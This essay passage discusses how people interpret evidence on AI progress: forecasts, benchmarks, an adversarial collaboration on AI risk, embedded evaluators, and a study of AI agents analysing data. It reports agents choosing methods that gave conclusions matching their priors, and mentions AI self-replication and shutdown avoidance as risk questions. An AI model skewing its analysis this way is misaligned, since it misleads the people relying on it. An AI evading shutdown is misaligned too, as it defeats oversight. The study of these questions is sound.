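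It helps to ask whether someone held the new criterion before the result. Gowers first set out the two attitudes to problem-solving in an essay a quarter of a century ago, so he didn't invent the distinction to protect himself from AI. It also helps to ask whether the person applies the criterion to human work. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and conclude that the AI "proofs" don't qualify. The idea isn't new, since philosophers have argued about proofs too long for anyone to read ever since computers helped to settle the four-colour theorem in 1976. But Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, notes that the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully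 absorb. Anyone who accepts that proof but rejects Alpöge's as incomprehensible needs to explain the difference.

A new criterion, even a well-founded one, doesn't make an old forecast more accurate. The researchers who gave a median date of 2054 were predicting when AI would solve such a problem, not when people would understand the solution, and their date was far too late. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus may be right about how much Alpöge contributed, but that doesn't justify his earlier remark.

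Enthusiasts shift their criteria too. After Bloom's correction in October 2025, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature, then said that searching the literature is hard. He was right, and the search was useful, but Weil had announced solutions to previously unsolved problems.

Yudkowsky says that the Riemann hypothesis was the result most often named in advance as a warning sign. If so, solving it is better evidence than solving a problem that someone picks out afterward, because AI might have solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it. But people who fear AI face an awkward question about whether they would also have counted the opposite outcome as evidence. If the hypothesis had remained unsolved until 2035, the people who named it should have been somewhat reassured, and it would be useful to know how many of them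 would have said so.

A criterion can also turn out to be better than its critics thought. Todd had suspected that a high score on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, would be weak evidence that an AI system could find new mathematics. AI systems began to achieve high scores and find new mathematics in the same year.

Understanding may be the next disputed criterion. Rubinstein has already drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems, though it is incomplete and relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. If AI systems finish such a guide and mathematicians learn new methods from it, those who said in September that understanding was the real goal should count it as a success. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, recalls an old saying that people call whatever computers can already do "machine learning" and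 keep "artificial intelligence" for what they can't.

### Conceding the direction but not the speed

Williams proposes a way for sceptics to take such results seriously without adopting the superintelligence perspective. Each claim in that perspective combines a direction, such as AI coming to do most AI research, with a speed and a scale. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and the scale. He also thinks none of them is decisive, so governments should plan for the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

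The first of those arguments rests on priors. Extraordinary upheavals are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs very strong evidence. The 2022 tournament gives this some support, since predicting no change did as well as the forecasters. But the same caution presumably led superforecasters to underestimate the chance of the Olympiad medal, which they put at 2.3%.

Sceptics also concede little by agreeing that AI will keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor already expect it to, and an undated claim that AI will eventually do something can hardly turn out false. The disagreement that matters is over speed. Sceptics mostly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would advance. Those who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, but that record covers only a couple of years of much weaker systems.

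Claude and Alpöge found the Riemann proof in months, and volunteers checked it in a day, but Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to extract its ideas. A sceptic who accepts Williams's advice could predict how many years, and define what would count as success, before the answer is known.

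## Which ways of presenting evidence reduce polarized reading

Deciding in advance what would count as success is one of many proposed ways to reduce biased reading. Researchers have tested some of these methods in randomised experiments, mostly on American politics. AI companies and evaluators have adopted others, but no one has measured whether these bring opposing readers closer together. The table ranks the methods by how strong the evidence is that they do.

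| Format | Evidence that it narrows the gap | Tested on AI questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for correct answers | Randomised experiments in which the party gap fell by half or more | Not as a remedy |
| Asking about the opposite result | A small randomised experiment in which the bias disappeared | No |
| Showing a graph instead of text | One direct randomised comparison | No |
| Comparing rival interpretations | One study with 55 participants | No |
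| Researching the topic first | No difference between two versions, and no untreated group | No |
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 participants whose estimates barely moved | Yes |
| Fixed thresholds, hidden tests, equal preparation, expert reports, embedded evaluators | No measurements of readers | In use or proposed for AI, but not tested on readers |
| Using an AI model as a neutral reader | Agents' own conclusions followed their priors | Not on evidence about AI |

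Leaving out insults would rank near the top, since Kim found that hostility drove the parties further apart. It can also be combined with any of the other methods.

### Paying for correct answers

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues asked Americans factual questions whose answers made one party look good, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Offering randomly chosen participants money for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. In a second experiment, they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap fell by about 80%. In *You Cannot be Serious*, published the same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that paying for accuracy removed roughly half of the party gap in people's descriptions of the economy.

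Payments had the largest effects of any format in the table, but they didn't give anyone new information. Many participants apparently knew the right answer, or knew that they didn't know it, and gave their party's answer when no money was at stake. So payment mostly reveals that people disagree less than polls suggest. Some public statements about AI may also misrepresent what the speaker believes. If a commentator declares that progress has stalled but won't bet on it, readers have some reason to doubt that the commentator believes it.

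Paying people for accurate answers only works if somebody can establish the right answer. In many disputes about AI, nobody can do that until years later, which is why forecasters score predictions after the event. Payment also can't correct an honest mistake. When Dreyfuss and Raux paid people to predict ChatGPT's performance accurately, the participants still assumed that questions hard for humans would be hard for ChatGPT.

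### Asking about the opposite result

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston again gave students two invented studies on the death penalty, one on each side. They gave one group no special instructions and asked a second to be as fair and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked a third to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result.

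The appeal to fairness made no detectable difference. Students with and without it preferred the study that agreed with them and reported becoming surer of their views. The researchers detected neither effect in the third group.

The third instruction is the same-standard check, given to people as they read. It probably worked better than the appeal to fairness because biased readers already believe they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing to do differently. The comparison also makes it less likely that the third group was only trying to please the researchers, since the second group had a stronger hint about what the researchers wanted.

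However, the experiment was small and, like the 1979 study, relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Nobody seems to have repeated it with a benchmark score instead of a murder rate, though that would be easy to do. A news article about a new model could include the question in one sentence.

The exercise can backfire if people overdo it. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that asking people to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently made them see the actual outcome as more inevitable. People seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that there were few. With AI results, the question should also be about the reason for an objection, because someone like Reader B can honestly find a low score more convincing than a high one.

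### Graphs, rival interpretations and research

*The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions* (2019), by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, reports three experiments that showed Americans charts of insurgent attacks in Iraq, jobs under President Obama and global temperatures. The charts reduced false beliefs, including among people with political reasons to resist the information. Only the temperature experiment compared a chart with a text making the same point, and the chart worked better.

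Nyhan and Reifler's charts plotted quantities that most people understand, such as jobs and temperature. The most argued-over piece of evidence about AI, METR's chart, is also a graph, but people dispute what its vertical axis means, and drawing the line more clearly won't resolve that. Its logarithmic scale adds to the confusion. The chart would probably divide readers less if it also showed the horizons at 80% success and the range of uncertainty for each model.

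Nyhan and Reifler also tested self-affirmation, in which people first write about something they value in themselves so that an unwelcome fact feels less threatening. It had no consistent benefit. Kahan and his colleagues had suggested it as a remedy, but Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that the idea came from research on stereotype threat that has not replicated well.

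In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman had participants consider competing interpretations of a table of figures before answering. Highly numerate participants were then more likely than less numerate ones to pick a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman concluded that numerate people were biased when they came up with an answer themselves, but not when they evaluated reasons for answers they were given.

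If that is right, anyone publishing a surprising AI result should print the two or three most plausible explanations beside it. For a high score, these might be skill, leaked test data and a scoring error, each with the evidence for it. This is easy to do, but the support for it is weak. Kahan's objections to this small study apply here too. The result also compares numerate people with less numerate ones, so it doesn't show how much the exercise helped either group. Whoever chooses the explanations can also leave out an inconvenient one.

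Connor and his colleagues tried a more ambitious exercise with 746 people, mostly British. They asked participants to spend ten minutes reading about either skin cream or a strict immigration policy, then showed them a table on the same subject. For the reading, half used rbutr, a website that pairs articles with rebuttals, and half searched the internet in their own way.

Participants who used rbutr were about 2 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly, but the data are consistent with anything from about 5 points worse to 9 points better. Both groups did badly, and only 43% of participants found the right answer. That is worse than guessing and about the same as in Kahan's original study, where nobody did research beforehand. Political views still affected answers about immigration.

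Some participants reported that rbutr was hard to use or broken. More seriously, every participant did one exercise or the other, so the experiment can't show how ten minutes of research compares with none. The similarity to Kahan's figure is discouraging, but Kahan studied different people in a different country. Asking readers to "do their own research" on an AI result takes far more of their time than asking them a well-chosen question, and no evidence here suggests it makes them fairer.

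### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the method before they know the result. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) used this approach with 6,181 participants to test three rival hypotheses about political ideology and people's willingness to update their beliefs on evidence. Because advocates of each hypothesis help to choose the test, they have fewer grounds to reject it afterwards.

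The best-known attempt on AI was looser because participants exchanged arguments and forecasts instead of running an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had shown how much superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptical of it. The concerned participants were all experts in the field. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, which takes such risks seriously, had referred them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

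Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
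|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even that small movement may have had little to do with the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 was released. The subtitle of the published version (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the study as "exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

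The exercise did rule out some explanations for the gap. Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they weren't talking past each other, and people who give up 80 hours are not refusing to engage. Four questions divided them most:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
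- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. In Bayesian terms these assumptions are priors, and neither side had evidence that could change the other's within eight weeks.

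Changing the question narrowed the gap more than the arguments did. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. People who seem to disagree by a factor of more than a hundred may partly be disagreeing about dates and definitions, which a headline with a single figure for "AI risk" hides.

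The format takes hundreds of hours of work, and its results are imprecise because it had 22 participants and no comparison group. Social ties can also undermine it. For both groups, one of the most informative future signs was whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers think people would mostly take this as a hint of new evidence, but a desire to agree with their group could also explain the result.

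### When agreement about the near future doesn't help

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The organisers calculated that the answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. People could still disagree about the answer, because "avoiding being switched off" could mean renting space from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

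Bayes' rule makes reductions larger than 5% difficult to find. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance of some result by 2030 that would move them to 5% and 3%. The average of each person's possible future estimates, weighted by probability, must equal their current estimate, so the absence of that result must move them to 30% and 0.5%. The gap would then be 2 points with a probability of 20% and 29.5 points with a probability of 80%, which averages 24 points, the same as the current gap. A future result can be expected to narrow a gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is.

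*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both writing teams published in *Asterisk* in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where some members of the teams looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

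Both sides agreed that AI would soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that developers should be more open about safety, and that a secret burst of self-improving AI would be dangerous. Both expected that AI able to match or beat the best people at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer, while the three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

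They still disagreed about how much benchmark scores show about real work, and whether automating AI research would lead to explosive progress or run into obstacles outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The statement is useful to legislators, who can act on points that both camps accept. But if the two sides really assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen before 2029, no event before then can be expected to settle their argument. The authors recognized this problem and promised to work on measures that would distinguish early between the two futures they expect.

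Claims that both camps accept can also be wrong. The authors wrote that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That already looks wrong, at least for mathematics, because most of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 reportedly came from a single prompt. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, also departs from some of what the camps had agreed on. One advantage of the renewed disagreement is that the events of 2027 can now do more to bring the sides together.

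Kapoor and Narayanan have started a project called CRUX with other researchers, though nobody who wrote "AI 2027" co-wrote its first paper, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). CRUX tests AI on long, messy tasks in the real world, because good benchmark scores don't show whether a model can, in the paper's examples, ship a real product or deal with a government bureaucracy. This answers the complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy. But such tests are slow, hard to repeat exactly and dependent on human judgment of the result, so readers who dislike the outcome will have other things to object to.

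### Thresholds fixed in advance and hidden tests

Several AI companies publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit to stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. Fixing the threshold before the test should make it harder to dismiss the result afterwards as unimportant. Lilley and Wheaton's experiment offers some indirect support, since stating a response in advance made people fairer, but only briefly and only on the question they had answered.

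Thresholds work best when a test can show plainly that a model has crossed them. AISI's simulated networks came close to being such a test, and the institute agreed with OpenAI's decision to rate two models "Critical" for cyber risk. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research needs far more interpretation, and METR could say only that the company's models had plausibly crossed it. With a threshold like that, people argue about whether a result crosses it instead of whether the result is alarming. A company that sets its own thresholds can also revise them when they become inconvenient, and one set years ahead may measure the wrong thing.

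A high score on a hidden test, whose questions could not have leaked, would close most of the gap between Readers A and B, more than any other format here. But this result comes from a calculation, and real readers may find another reason for doubt.

Sceptics may doubt that a secret test was hidden from the developer. In January 2025, weeks after OpenAI announced a striking score on the FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI had to explain that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch kept some problems back, but the news gave sceptics reasonable grounds for suspicion, which earlier disclosure would have weakened. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions. OpenAI found SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests by examining individual problems, which readers can't do with a secret test.

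Testers can instead keep replacing the questions with harder ones as models improve. Researchers in Moritz Hardt's group proved that progress with this method can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Hardt's case for equal preparation

Hardt, a computer scientist at the institute, has made the most developed proposals for repairing benchmarks. Benchmarks have changed minds before. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that a 1987 speech-recognition test showed the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped dry up interest and funding. A neural network's win on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started their revival.

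Hardt first proposes trusting rankings more than scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains that a model's score on one set of images is a poor predictor of its score on another, but the order of the models usually stays the same. Researchers built a deliberately messy collection called ImageNot, retrained the important models of the ImageNet era on it, and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

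Language models broke this pattern because nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on. Hardt compares them to students, one of whom may have crammed for the exam. He proposes that testers give each model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's tau:

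τ = share of model pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in opposite orders

The average rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ranked two models in opposite orders 24% of the time without the training and 12% of the time with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Preparing models equally for a task may also resolve part of the dispute about emergent abilities. In a paper listed among the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Foundations of Computation Members Publications*, Hardt and his co-authors report that sudden jumps in performance, including those that a change of scoring rule can't explain, largely vanish once they adjust for how much each model had trained for the task. Better preparation by their developers may partly explain why larger and newer models seemed to acquire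 skills suddenly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and on benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version based on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that produces similar agreement without a separate set of training examples. Both versions require testers to train the models, which companies with closed models would have to allow.

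Equal preparation measures what a model could do after more training, which is not what most readers want to know. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is better for judging a model as its users will find it. The camps also don't argue much about rankings. Sceptics and enthusiasts can agree that Claude Fable 5.2 beats its predecessor and still disagree about whether either can replace a programmer. Hardt's proposals would help most where one side suspects that a company has taught its model to pass the test.

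Hardt compares combining many benchmarks into one index to holding an election, where no way of adding up preferences is perfect. Adding some weak models to a popular index, Hardt notes, can change the order of the best ones. A reader who sees a model move from second place to first should therefore check whether the model itself changed or only the list of models.

### Expert reports and embedded evaluators

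Most readers will never examine a benchmark, so they rely on someone else to judge the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses it for governments. About a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate an advisory panel. The report summarises the research, describes where experts disagree and makes no policy recommendations, which gives people with different politics less to object to.

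The International AI Safety Report's main drawback is how long it takes to produce. Writing for the first full edition ended in early December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for its model o3 that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them at the front. Capabilities have advanced faster since. A text that a hundred experts can all accept may also be so balanced that every camp can find a sentence to quote. Nobody appears to have measured whether reading the report brings people closer together, and decades of similar reports on climate change didn't stop Americans from dividing over the issue.

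Embedded evaluators work faster and see more than outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

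This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, when the company could have vetoed the whole document. It also lets evaluators check claims that outsiders couldn't otherwise test, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research. But readers can't see what the evaluator saw. Mowshowitz and Naam reacted in opposite ways to METR's heavily redacted estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, so the new access did little to bring their views closer.

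Redactions would divide readers less if the evaluator stated what kind of evidence was missing and whether it made the conclusion stronger or weaker. METR did something like this when it disclosed that withheld examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Comparing evaluators to bank examiners flatters the companies, because examiners have a legal right of access that a bank can't revoke. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission and work beside its staff every day may become reluctant to offend it. Publishing the terms of access, including any right to end it, would let readers judge that risk.

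### An AI model as a neutral reader

An AI model might seem a good judge of disputed evidence because it won't lose friends over its conclusions and can read a 300-page safety report in minutes. In August 2026, Eddie Yang of Purdue University tested how four AI agents analyse data when only the description of the data changes. The resulting paper, *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, covers 1,800 runs on invented data about medicine, elections and war.

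In the medical task, agents received 20,000 artificial patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang told them that the exposure was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or an unnamed "X", but the numbers were identical in each case. He had built a real harmful effect into the data. He had also designed the data so that the harm would appear to shrink or vanish if an agent mistakenly adjusted for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure.

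Before the experiment, all four agents had rated alcohol as a more likely cause of cancer than the vaccine. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, then consistently found the exposure harmful when it was alcohol but mostly did not when it was the vaccine. Similarly, agents found more manipulation in the same election returns when Yang described them as Venezuelan rather than American.

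A strong prior could justify some of this, since a surprising result about a widely studied vaccine deserves more doubt than one about alcohol. But the agents also changed their methods. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis that fell into the trap in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. After finding the right analysis, it ran about four times as many further commands in the vaccine runs as in the alcohol runs.

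Yang then reversed the data so that the exposure did nothing and the trap created a false appearance of harm. If the agents had sincerely believed that vaccine data require the flawed adjustment, they should have kept using it for the vaccine. GLM-5.2 instead used it in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs, and Gemini showed a smaller reversal. Claude avoided the trap completely this time. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems about right. The agents chose methods partly based on the conclusions those methods produced, but that doesn't establish that they wanted anything.

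Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2's conclusions about alcohol and vaccines. It originally found harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 points. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang specified exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when he also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no conclusions barely changed with the description in the medical and war tasks but changed somewhat in the election task. It often applied one fixed rule regardless of the result.

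Nobody has run this experiment on evidence about AI, where a model may be biased for further reasons. Its training data includes years of argument from every camp, and a company that sells AI trained it. Hardt notes that models acting as judges favour their own answers. Statistical corrections exist, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than having people mark twice as many answers.

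The same-standard check is weak when applied to other people because they remember the first result when they see the opposite one, but an AI agent can judge each result with no memory of the other. A newspaper could give an agent METR's data with the trend reversed, or a safety test with the developer's name changed, and see whether its objections to the method stay the same. Running the check fifty times would cost little, and publishing the transcripts would let both camps inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

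The camps would still have to agree on the agent and its instructions before seeing its answer, or each would pick an agent that agreed with it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues give AI a smaller role in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, where it assists opposing scientists who remain responsible for the dispute. Removing names from the data is another partial solution, but an agent may recognise a famous graph without its labels. It would also lose information about which test was used and when the model was trained, which it needs to judge whether the test could have leaked.
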